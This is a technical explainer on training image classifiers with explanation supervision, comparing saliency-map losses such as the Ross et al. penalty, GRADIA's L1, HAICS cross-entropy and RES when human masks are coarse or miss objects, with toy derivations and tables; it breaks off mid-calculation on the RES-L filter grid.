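# Supervising saliency maps on images with coarse or incomplete human annotation

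## How human marks are used to train a model's saliency maps

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "bicycle", "pneumonia" or "wild nature". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers called weights. A network can return the correct label without using the right part of the picture. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues give the example of a network that treats a person as evidence for a bicycle because the two often appear together in the training photographs. The person is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

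A saliency map is a grid of scores for how much each part of an image contributed to the model's prediction. Researchers first used these maps to inspect trained models. Explanation supervision uses them during training. People mark the regions that matter, and their marks form a mask, a grid with a one for every marked pixel and a zero for every other. Training then reduces an added loss, a number that measures how much the model's map differs from the mask.

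People usually mark images with rough outlines or boxes, and they tend to stop once they have marked enough to make their point. The problem is how to train a model on these marks without teaching it to ignore evidence that people left unmarked.

### Two ways to compute the map

The older kind of map measures how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

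$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The input gradient has one value for every pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the channels at each pixel, giving a saliency map with the same resolution as the image. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, produces the whole map.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper in the network. A convolutional network turns the image into stacks of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such stack, where the patterns are closest to whole objects and parts of objects but still have a position. Write $A^k$ for feature map number $k$, $Z$ for the number of cells in it and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. The method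 first averages the gradient over each feature map, to find how much that map matters to the class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets every negative value to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$S^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than just the target object.

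The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a network common at the time, it has 14 by 14 cells, and since VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. But Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives clearly different maps for "cat" and "dog", while the pixel-level gradient methods that Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with gave nearly identical ones.

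### The training objective

Explanation supervision adds one term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is small when the predicted labels are right, and the explanation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$ is small when the saliency map fits the human mask. The guidance strength λ sets their relative weight. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) adds a third term that regularises the explanations to limit overfitting, but the two-term form is more usual and has hardly changed. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) still uses it, adding a loss that compares Grad-CAM maps with experts' boxes, weighted by a coefficient called α, to the classification loss.

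Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the loss. The explanation loss can therefore be used in training only if the map is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights. Input gradients and Grad-CAM both qualify. Since both already contain derivatives, training has to differentiate a second time, which takes extra computing time but is routine for modern software. Some other explanation methods treat the network as a black box and perturb the input many times to see how the output changes. LIME is the best known of these, and its slowness alone nearly rules it out. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation of a small digit image and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient.

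λ is hard to choose. The usual method is to keep the value with the best accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut as the training set, this favors models that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two loss terms have about the same magnitude. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ made the classification loss negligible, and the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

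### Three explanation losses

Most of the later methods are variations on three losses published between 2017 and 2022.

Ross and colleagues penalised the input gradient at pixels that an annotator had declared irrelevant. Let $R_d$ be 1 for such a pixel and 0 for any other, and let $\hat{y}_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. For one image the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \sum_d \Big(R_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_k\Big)^2$$

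They considered the opposite approach, forcing gradients to be large at relevant pixels, but rejected it because a confident model's gradients should be small even at the pixels that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. To test the penalty, they put a small grey square in a corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the penalty was applied with the squares marked as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

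In this formula a pixel with $R_d = 0$ adds nothing to the loss. Most later datasets have marks for what is relevant, however, so researchers turned the mask around. With $M_{ij}$ for the mask and $s_{ij}$ for the saliency divided by its largest value, the version that Rao and colleagues test is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})\,s_{ij}^2$$

An outside penalty is a loss on all saliency that falls outside the marked region. Its formula is almost the same as that of the original penalty from Ross and colleagues, but it treats a pixel as irrelevant merely because nobody marked it. They had tried something similar on tiny artificial images, where they knew exactly which pixels determined the answer, a certainty that hand-drawn marks on photographs don't provide. When they penalised saliency everywhere except the relevant corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than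 100 examples, while an unguided network needed almost 10,000.

GRADIA, a method for fine-tuning a trained network on corrected maps, compares the Grad-CAM map with the mask at every pixel. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, settled on the absolute difference, also known as the L1 distance. Averaged over an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels it reads

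$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} |M_{ij} - s_{ij}|$$

The loss reaches zero only if saliency is 1 everywhere inside the mask and 0 everywhere outside. It therefore pushes the map towards filling the mask evenly, including any background inside it. Gao and colleagues had already considered imprecise drawing when choosing the distance. They found that the squared difference was more sensitive to annotators' errors and gave high losses along the borders of the marks, which might not belong to the object.

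The third loss comes from HAICS, a browser tool in which people scribble corrections over a network's attention maps. Shen, Liao and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Human-AI interactive and continuous sensemaking*. It uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, and treats each pixel as one such prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big[M_{ij}\log s_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\log(1-s_{ij})\big]$$

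The left-hand part pushes saliency up inside the mask, and the right-hand part pushes it down outside. Later papers describe HAICS differently. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a cross-entropy over both positive and negative marks. Rao and colleagues keep only the left-hand part, so their loss doesn't penalize saliency outside the mask. The "HAICS" results in these two papers therefore come from different losses.

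The table shows what each of two pixels adds to each loss before averaging. One is unmarked and has a high saliency of 0.8, and the other is marked and has a low saliency of 0.1.

| Loss | Unmarked pixel, saliency 0.8 | Marked pixel, saliency 0.1 | Map with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside penalty | 0.64 | 0 | 0 outside, anything inside |
| L1 distance | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 outside, 1 inside |
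| Cross-entropy, both parts | 1.61 | 2.30 | 0 outside, 1 inside |
| Cross-entropy, inside part only | 0 | 2.30 | anything outside, 1 inside |

L1 and cross-entropy remain the standard choices for comparing a map with a mask. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) name both when they define the explanation loss in *From Attribution to Action*.

### Scoring the map

The usual measure of how well a saliency map matches a human mask is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. To turn the saliency map into a region, the evaluator picks a threshold and keeps the pixels above it. If the mask covers 100 pixels, the thresholded map covers 80 and they share 60, the total area is 120 and the IoU is 0.5. The RES experiments used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while Rao and colleagues chose theirs on held-out images, so their IoU figures are not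 directly comparable. Thresholding also makes IoU unsuitable as a loss, because the thresholding step is not differentiable.

IoU measures plausibility, which is how well a saliency map agrees with human marks. Fidelity is how well the map reflects what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) stresses that plausibility does not guarantee fidelity, since a model can produce a map that looks right to people and still use a shortcut.

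Tests of what a model relies on usually delete or alter pixels and record the effect on the prediction. These tests can rank regions quite differently from the way people do. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions people had marked lowered a classifier's score much more than deleting random regions of equal size. Deleting the entire image lowered the score further, although a mask of the entire image poorly matches what people marked.

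A map can also improve considerably with little change in accuracy. In their main test of GRADIA, Gao and colleagues used 5,000 photographs and a network that classified the person in each as a man or a woman. One annotator drew masks for 295 photographs where the prediction was wrong or the map looked unreasonable. Fine-tuning with these masks gave an average IoU of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning without them. Accuracy was 82.9% with the masks and 82.1% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

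### What people draw, and where it goes wrong

Annotators for GRADIA and RES drew outlines, which the software turned into masks. A scribble is quicker to draw than an outline but less precise. *MONAI Label* (2022), which describes a tool for labelling medical scans, compares scribbling to drawing with a pen on paper. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object. It is much easier to obtain than a segmentation mask, which assigns every pixel to the object or the background and can come from careful human work or from another model.

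Gaze differs from all of these because it records where people look, and it gives a graded map instead of a binary one. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) used human attention maps both to judge saliency maps and to train the method that produces them. This is a related use of human data, but it makes the explanations more like human attention without retraining the classifier.

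The mask must be on the same grid as the saliency map, however the mask was made. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) projects radiologists' boxes directly onto the Grad-CAM grid. Each cell at the edge of a box must then count as inside or outside the box, and with cells 16 pixels wide, this rounding alone can shift the edge by several pixels.

Errors in the drawing matter more. Gao and colleagues' *RES* proposes a training method that tolerates such errors, and illustrates them with a photograph of wildflowers that the model should label "wild nature". The annotator's rough outline of the flowers cuts off parts of the petals. The strip between the outline and the true edge is boundary error, which can run inward, as it does here, or outward. One flower has no outline, which makes it a missed region, meaning an unmarked region that contains evidence for the label. Most unmarked regions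 in most images are irrelevant, but the mask records a zero for the missed flower just as it does for bare ground.

Boxes cause a different error, over-coverage, in which the mark includes background. A rectangle around a lesion "also encloses normal tissue", however carefully the radiologist places it. Even the tightest square around a circular lesion is about one fifth background, and the box around a long, thin, diagonal lesion is mostly background.

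These errors affect the score as well as the training, because the marks on the test images usually come from the same kind of annotator. Suppose a photograph shows five flowers of equal size and the annotator outlines only four. A map that exactly covers all five flowers has an IoU of 0.8, while one that exactly covers only the four outlined flowers has an IoU of 1.

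## Why penalising unmarked pixels can remove useful features

Failing to mark a flower distorts the map's score. If the loss penalises saliency on every unmarked pixel, it also trains the model to stop using that flower. Gao and colleagues named this problem in the *RES* paper. How much it harms the model depends on what the missed region would have added to the marked one. This harm can be calculated exactly in a model with only two weights.

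### Two flowers and one outline

Suppose that half of all photographs show wild nature ($y = 1$) and half don't ($y = -1$). Two parts of each image carry evidence, and one number describes each part:

$$x_1 = y + e_1, \qquad x_2 = y + e_2$$

The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of $f$. The annotator outlines only part 1.

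The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$, so $w_2$ is the input gradient of the unmarked part, and the outside penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$. With squared error as the classification loss, training minimises

$$E[(y-f)^2] + \lambda w_2^2 = (1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \lambda w_2^2$$

The first term on the right is the part of the signal that the model fails to reproduce, and the next two are the noise that it lets in. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ to zero gives

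$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + (2+\lambda)w_2 = 1$$

and therefore

$$w_2 = \frac{0.5}{1.5+\lambda}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1-w_2}{2}$$

The model's accuracy is $\Phi\big((w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}\big)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. In the last two columns of the table, the test images change but the training images stay the same.

| λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Squared error | Accuracy | Accuracy if part 1 is only noise | Accuracy if part 2 reverses |
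|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.46 | 86.1% | 53.6% | 81.7% |
| limit | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Without the penalty on unmarked pixels, the model averages two noisy readings. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ lowers accuracy by about one point, and a very large penalty leaves the model with only one reading.

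Guidance reduces accuracy more when something hides part 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the unguided model can still use part 2 and is right 84.1% of the time, while the fully guided model, with $w_2 = 0$, does no better than chance. Any finite λ leaves $w_2$ slightly above zero, which is enough to match the unguided model's accuracy, but only if $x_1$ is exactly zero. If another object covers part 1 and contributes unrelated noise, a small $w_2$ is no longer enough, and accuracy falls steadily as λ grows.

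Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty partly because human marks may be imprecise. They also showed that a penalty can make a neural network give up valid evidence. Their artificial images had five by five pixels, and two rules separated the classes: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule, which held in both the training and test images. When they penalised the corners, it switched to the other rule, and when they penalised both sets of pixels, it did no better than guessing. Marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, was enough to cause the switch, and marking 50 was enough if every training batch included marked images.

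### The same outline beside a shortcut

Let part 1 be a bicycle and part 2 the person standing next to it. In the training photographs, the person predicts the label as well as before, so $x_2 = y + e_2$ and training produces the same weights. In deployment, the relationship reverses and $x_2 = -y + e_2$. The unguided model's two readings then cancel on average, so it is right half the time. The fully guided model does not use the person, so its accuracy stays at 84.1%.

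The training data for this case has the same numbers, labels and marks as the data for the missed flower, yet the flower needs $\lambda = 0$ and this case needs a very large λ. On held-out images from the same source, $\lambda = 0$ performs best in both cases. Whoever sets λ therefore needs other information, such as images from the place where the model will be used, or a mark showing that part 2 is irrelevant. A selective penalty, which applies only to pixels explicitly marked as relevant or irrelevant, would leave $w_2$ at one third in both cases, which is right for the flower but wrong for the person.

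The marked feature may also be the unstable one. If the marked feature $x_1$ reverses and the unmarked feature $x_2$ does not, the fully guided model is right only 15.9% of the time, compared with 50% for the unguided model.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports experiments with masks of irrelevant pixels, including masks for ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which a bandage can act as a shortcut. The images are divided into predefined groups, and accuracy on the worst group tends to be low when a model relies on a shortcut. On ISIC, the input-gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%.

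This penalty acted only on pixels declared irrelevant, so relevant pixels that the annotation missed are not the obvious explanation for the lower average accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues found that the model had become insensitive to the relevant pixels too. They argue that the older penalty works well only with strong weight decay, an extra loss that shrinks all the weights and so weakens the useful features. Their own method penalises the gradient at altered copies of each image as well as at the image itself. One version reached 87.3% accuracy on average and 78.2% on the worst group, so the loss of accuracy was avoidable. On a set of plant photographs, even the older penalty raised both average and worst-group accuracy, though its worst-group results varied widely between runs.

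Omissions have the opposite effect when a mask marks irrelevant pixels. The penalty doesn't apply to a region left out of such a mask, so the model may keep a shortcut but doesn't lose evidence. When Ghitu and colleagues removed the masks from more and more of the digit images with grey squares, worst-group accuracy under the older penalty fell quickly.

### When leaving out a feature must cost accuracy

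The loss in the two-flower case follows from a general result. Hong and colleagues prove it as Lemma 4 of the paper that introduces ALIGN, a method that learns its own masks. Let $x_O$ be all the relevant features of an image and $x_S$ the subset that a mask keeps. Under squared error, the best possible predictor is the conditional mean of the label, and the lemma says that

$$E\big[(y - E[y \mid x_O])^2\big] \le E\big[(y - E[y \mid x_S])^2\big]$$

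The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the uncertainty about $y$ that remains after seeing $x_S$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x_S) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x_O) \mid x_S\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[y \mid x_O] \mid x_S\big)$$

Averaged over all images, the left side is the lowest error possible with the subset, and the first term on the right is the lowest error possible with all the relevant features. The second term measures how much the prediction would still change if the missing features were added. This term is a variance, so it cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. Its average is exactly how much omitting those features raises the lowest possible error.

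Hong and colleagues state that the inequality is strict if some omitted feature still depends on the label once $x_S$ is known. That condition is exact for a label with two values. For a numerical target, the omitted feature must change the mean of $y$, because a feature that changes only the spread of $y$ does not reduce the lowest possible expected squared error. They prove the same inequality for cross-entropy, where the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the label given the features.

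In the flower example, the best possible predictor is $\tanh(x_1+x_2)$, with a squared error of 0.23. The best predictor that uses only part 1 is $\tanh(x_1)$, with a squared error of 0.45. In the coloured images, either rule alone determines the class, so the lowest achievable error is the same with one rule as with both.

Most image parts probably fall between these extremes, because their errors are partly correlated. Bad light, for example, blurs both flowers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, using both parts gives 87.6% accuracy instead of 92.1%, while one part alone gives 84.1%. At a correlation of 1, the second part adds nothing on ordinary images, although it would still help if something hid the first. A model can therefore lose this backup without any change in its ordinary test accuracy.

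The lemma compares the best possible predictors on images like the training images. With few training examples, a model may do better with fewer features, as Ross and colleagues' network did on their artificial images. The lemma also doesn't address shortcuts, which matter when new images differ from the training images.

Hong and colleagues give another bound for changed images, Lemma 2. It limits the change in squared error to four times the change in the average prediction, provided that labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1 and the distribution of labels is unchanged. The bound fails when a shortcut reverses. Suppose a model outputs a background feature that equals $y$ in training and $-y$ in use, and both labels are equally common. Its average prediction is zero in both places, so the bound allows no change in error, yet the error rises from 0 to 4. The proof wrongly assumes that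 the average of $y f(x)$ can change no more than the average of $f(x)$. Lemma 4 does not depend on this assumption.

### What a wrong zero does to the gradient

In *SomaNet*, Khateri, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) derive the training error at a single missed pixel. Their network finds the bodies of nerve cells in electron-microscope images of a fruit fly's brain. Annotators labelled only some of the cells, and the supervised loss treats everything else as background.

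For each pixel the network computes a number $z$ and turns it into a probability $\sigma(z)$ that the pixel belongs to a cell. Under cross-entropy with target $t$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}(t,\sigma(z))}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - t$$

A missed cell should have a target of 1, which gives a derivative of $\sigma(z)-1$. The training data label it 0, which gives $\sigma(z)$, so the derivative is too large by exactly 1 whatever the network predicts. If the network gives the pixel a probability of 0.9, the derivative should be −0.1, which pushes the prediction up slightly. Instead it is 0.9, which pushes the prediction down strongly. This downward push grows with the predicted probability, so training most strongly suppresses the missed cells that the network already recognises best.

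These errors all have the same sign, so adding more images with the same kind of omission doesn't average them out. But their effect depends on which objects the annotators miss. Suppose they skip one flower in five at random. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives every flower pixel a probability of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 still recovers all the flowers. If they always skip the small flowers, and the network can tell small from large, cross-entropy is lowest when it gives small-flower pixels a probability of zero.

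Khateri and colleagues add a loss on pairs of pixels, which trains the network to judge whether both belong to the same cell. Wrong pair labels sometimes push two pixels apart and sometimes pull them together, so the errors partly cancel. They describe this loss as less biased, though not free of bias.

Their derivation concerns a mask that the network predicts as its output. The constant error of 1 doesn't carry over to a saliency map, which is a by-product of a classifier's computation. If the saliency $s$ at a missed pixel enters the cross-entropy directly, the error in the derivative with respect to $s$ is $1/(s(1-s))$, or 6.25 at $s = 0.8$. For the L1 distance the error is always 2, and for the outside penalty it is $2s$. All three errors push saliency down, but this doesn't establish whether the model then relies less on the pixel.

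The losses also respond differently to occasional omissions. If annotators miss one flower in five at random and the model gives every flower the same saliency $s$, cross-entropy is lowest at $s = 0.8$. The L1 distance is lowest at $s = 1$, because marked flowers outnumber unmarked ones four to one. The outside penalty is lowest at $s = 0$. It has no term that rewards saliency on the marked flowers, so only the classification loss discourages the model from lowering $s$ to zero.

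### Evidence outside the mask in edited images

*Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of evidence in detectors that mark which parts of a picture an AI tool has altered. The tools are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The usual training mask shows where the user intended the edit, but the tool often encodes and decodes the whole picture, which can leave faint traces outside the masked area. Training on the mask treats those traces as authentic.

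Lee and colleagues tested the effect by training two detectors with the same main network on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. One learned from pixel masks, and the other only from labels marking each image as real or fake. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of flagged pixels that are fake with the share of fake pixels that the detector flags.

| Generator of the test images | Trained with pixel masks | Trained with image labels |
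|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 92.2 | 35.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 65.3 | 33.4 |
| SDXL | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 15.5 | 32.2 |
| Flux.1 | 3.4 | 29.4 |

Mask training was far better on the familiar generator and its close relative, but worse on the other three. A second network showed the same pattern, although its average over the four unfamiliar generators was about equal with either kind of training. In one example, a mask-trained detector flagged only an object-shaped area of a wholly synthetic picture.

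Lee and colleagues conclude that mask training suppresses real evidence outside the mask and encourages detectors to rely on patterns specific to one generator. That would match the case above where the marked part is the unstable one. But their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because they changed the network's final layers along with the labels, and a detector can fit one generator too closely even with perfect masks. Like the derivation for nerve cells, these results concern predicted masks, not saliency maps, so they make the same failure plausible in explanation supervision but don't demonstrate it.

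### How a coarse grid changes boundary errors

Missed objects are the more serious problem, but outlines also cut off edges, and how much this matters depends on the map's resolution. Hong and colleagues use Grad-CAM with ResNet-18, a common network, on images 224 pixels wide. Its last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. To compare the map with a mask, one can either shrink the mask to 7 by 7 cells or enlarge the map to the size of the image.

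Suppose the mask is shrunk to a grid in which each cell covers 32 pixels of the original image in each direction, and a cell counts as marked if the outline covers at least half of it. An annotator draws a straight edge 5 pixels too far inward. If the true edge lies 30 pixels into a cell, coverage drops from 94% to 78%, and the cell stays marked, so the error has no effect. If the true edge lies 20 pixels in, coverage drops from 63% to 47%, and the whole cell becomes unmarked, which moves the edge of the mask by 32 pixels.

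For an edge parallel to the grid and at a random position, the chance of such a flip is 5 in 32, so the average error is still 5 pixels. The grid removes most small errors but greatly enlarges the rest. Giving each cell its exact coverage instead of a zero or a one avoids the jump, since a value of 63% would only fall to 47%.

Small objects are affected more. A square object 20 pixels wide covers at most 39% of a cell, so the half-coverage rule never marks a cell for it. Even a carefully outlined square 45 pixels wide can go unmarked if it is centred on the corner where four cells meet, because it covers slightly less than half of each. An outside penalty then treats the entire object as background. Marking every cell that the outline touches prevents this but causes over-coverage, since the 20-pixel object could then have four marked cells, with a total area ten times its own.

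Enlarging the map reduces the effect of small boundary errors on the loss. Interpolation between neighbouring cells turns a sharp edge into a ramp 32 pixels wide. Even with a perfect outline, this ramp adds the equivalent of 8 mismatched pixels to an L1 loss for each pixel of edge length. If the ramp is centred on the true edge, an outline 5 pixels off raises that to about 8.8. With a perfectly sharp map, the same mistake would raise the mismatch from 0 to 5. The blur therefore hides most of the annotator's error, but it also prevents the map from following the object's edge closely.

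The detector of Lee and colleagues also has cells 32 pixels wide, because it divides images 512 pixels wide into a 16 by 16 grid. They report that it can miss edits about the size of a cell, or flag neighbouring pixels along with the edit. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer of a classifier would give a finer grid, but the patterns that layer detects are less like whole objects.

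## Outlines that miss objects: the RES experiments

Gao and colleagues built RES for annotations that are both imprecise and incomplete. They exclude unlabelled pixels from the explanation loss so that the model isn't penalised for highlighting objects the annotator missed. Gao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable and Interactive Representation Learning on Geometric Data*, calls RES the first method of its kind. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes DeepFuse, a tool that lets people redraw the boundaries of a network's saliency maps and fine-tunes the network with a version of the RES loss.

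### How the loss works

RES uses human marks for both relevant and irrelevant pixels. Let $F$ be 1 at pixels marked relevant and $C$ be 1 at pixels marked irrelevant, with each 0 elsewhere. Their difference $H = F - C$ is 1 for relevant pixels, −1 for irrelevant ones and 0 for unlabelled ones.

Gao and colleagues start from an ideal map $T$, which nobody can observe. The marks differ from it by some average distance $\alpha = E\|H-T\|$. For a saliency map $s$, the triangle inequality gives

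$$E\|s-T\| \;\ge\; E\|s-H\| - \alpha$$

Only disagreement beyond α is firm evidence against the map, so the loss includes only the excess, $\max(0, \|s-H\|-\alpha)$. Here α is a tolerance, although other papers use it for guidance strength. RES has no guidance strength and simply adds the explanation loss to the classification loss. Nobody can calculate α because $T$ is unknown, so Gao and colleagues choose it by trial.

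A map within α of the marks can still be 2α from the ideal if it differs from the marks in the same direction as the marks differ from the ideal. The tolerance also applies to the total difference over the whole image, so it allows saliency on bare ground as readily as saliency on a flower that the marks miss.

Human marks are binary, while saliency varies continuously. A map with 0.6 on every flower and 0.2 on everything else separates the two perfectly, yet every pixel still adds to its L1 distance from the marks. RES avoids this by comparing the marks with a two-valued map $b$, which is 1 where the saliency reaches a threshold $a$ and −1 elsewhere. A search finds the threshold that puts the most labelled pixels on the correct side. It takes time proportional to $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of relevant or irrelevant pixels, whichever is larger.

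A threshold alone would accept a map with 0.51 on the flowers and 0.49 on the grass. RES therefore adds a distance $d$ between the continuous map and a softened copy of the marks, $h(F,C)$, with values from 0 to 1. RES-G softens them with a fixed Gaussian filter, the kind of blur that photo editors offer. RES-L learns the filter during training. The full loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \max\big(0,\ \|(b-H)\cdot u\|-\alpha\big) + d\big(s\cdot u,\ h(F,C)\cdot u\big)$$

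where $u$ is 1 for labelled pixels and 0 for unlabelled ones, and the dots multiply the grids pixel by pixel. The factor $u$ makes the penalty selective.

The jump in $b$ at the threshold is not differentiable, so Gao and colleagues replace it with $\tanh(\gamma(s-a))$, a smooth curve from −1 to 1 that gets steeper as γ increases. They prove that the smooth version becomes equivalent to the jump as γ goes to infinity. The proof leaves out the case $s = a$, where tanh gives 0 for every γ and the jump gives 1. This case occurs because the search normally sets the threshold to the saliency of a labelled pixel, but it affects few pixels and is unlikely to matter much.

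### A missed flower on a six-cell grid

Suppose a photograph is divided into two rows of three cells. Each cell in the top row contains a flower, and their saliencies are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8. The annotator outlined the first two flowers but missed the third. The bottom row is all grass, with saliencies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The annotator marked the last two grass cells as irrelevant and left the first one unlabelled.

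With no smoothing and a tolerance of zero, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.6 puts all four labelled cells on the correct side, so the threshold term is zero. If $d$ is the sum of absolute differences, the distance term is $0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7$. The L1 loss also includes the other two cells and comes to 1.8. The table shows what happens when the map changes.

| Map | L1 loss | RES loss | RES loss without the negative marks |
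|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Missed flower lowered to 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Unlabelled grass raised to 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Every cell raised to 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

If the model stops highlighting the flower that the outline missed, its L1 loss falls by 0.8. Its RES loss doesn't fall, which is what Gao and colleagues wanted. But RES also doesn't penalize the model for highlighting the unlabelled grass, because the formula treats both cells the same way.

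The last column covers annotators who outline only relevant objects. The search can then set the threshold at the lowest saliency on any marked pixel, which makes the threshold term zero for every map. The distance term only raises saliency inside the marks. A map that is bright everywhere therefore has a loss of zero, so the explanation loss in RES discourages reliance on background only when there are explicit negative marks.

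Gao and colleagues do not say clearly how they obtained the negative marks. They describe a screen on which people drew the areas that helped them classify the image, and mention no separate step for irrelevant areas. In *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, released versions of both RES datasets with "factual" and "counterfactual" masks. The counterfactual masks are probably the negative marks. For the gender photographs, Zhang and colleagues describe factual masks for images where the captioned gender is clearly visible and counterfactual masks for images where it is not. By that description, many photographs would have only positive marks. If the search for a threshold runs on each image separately, the threshold term has no effect on those photographs.

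Negative marks are also rare elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues collected eight datasets with human or object masks, on subjects including lung nodules, pancreatic tumours and prohibited items in luggage. Only the two RES datasets have counterfactual masks. Using RES on the other six would mean either drawing negative marks or treating everything outside the positive ones as negative, and the second option brings back the original problem. A newer chest X-ray method, from *Learning from the Right Regions*, penalises evidence outside the radiologists' boxes but skips any diagnosis that has no box in the image.

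### What smoothing can repair

Gao and colleagues smooth the marks because outlines are imprecise. They want pixels near an outline to have intermediate target values, so that a small drawing error leads to only a small penalty. The factor $u$ limits this effect because it also multiplies the smoothed marks.

For example, the outline might end after pixel 4 in a row of pixels, and a small blur might set each pixel to half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

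| | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark after blurring | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Target in the RES loss | 1 | 0.75 | none | none |

The blur gives pixel 5 a value of 0.25, but $u$ is zero there and removes it. Smoothing therefore only lowers the targets just inside the outline and can't extend a mark into unlabelled pixels. Lowering them helps if the outline runs too far outward and pixel 4 is really grass. If the outline cuts off a petal that reaches pixel 5, as in the wildflower photograph, RES can at best leave pixel 5 alone, and smoothing lowers the target for pixel 4 below the correct value of 1.

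Smoothing can spread across an outline onto an adjacent pixel marked negative. If pixel 5 were marked negative, blurring $F$ would raise that pixel's target from 0 to 0.25.

The coarse grid of Grad-CAM complicates the matter. The learned filter in RES-L spans 64 by 64 pixels and moves in steps of 32, with a border of 16 extra pixels around the image. For an image 224 pixels wide, its output has

$$\frac{224 + 2\cdot 16 - 64}{32} + 1 = 7$$

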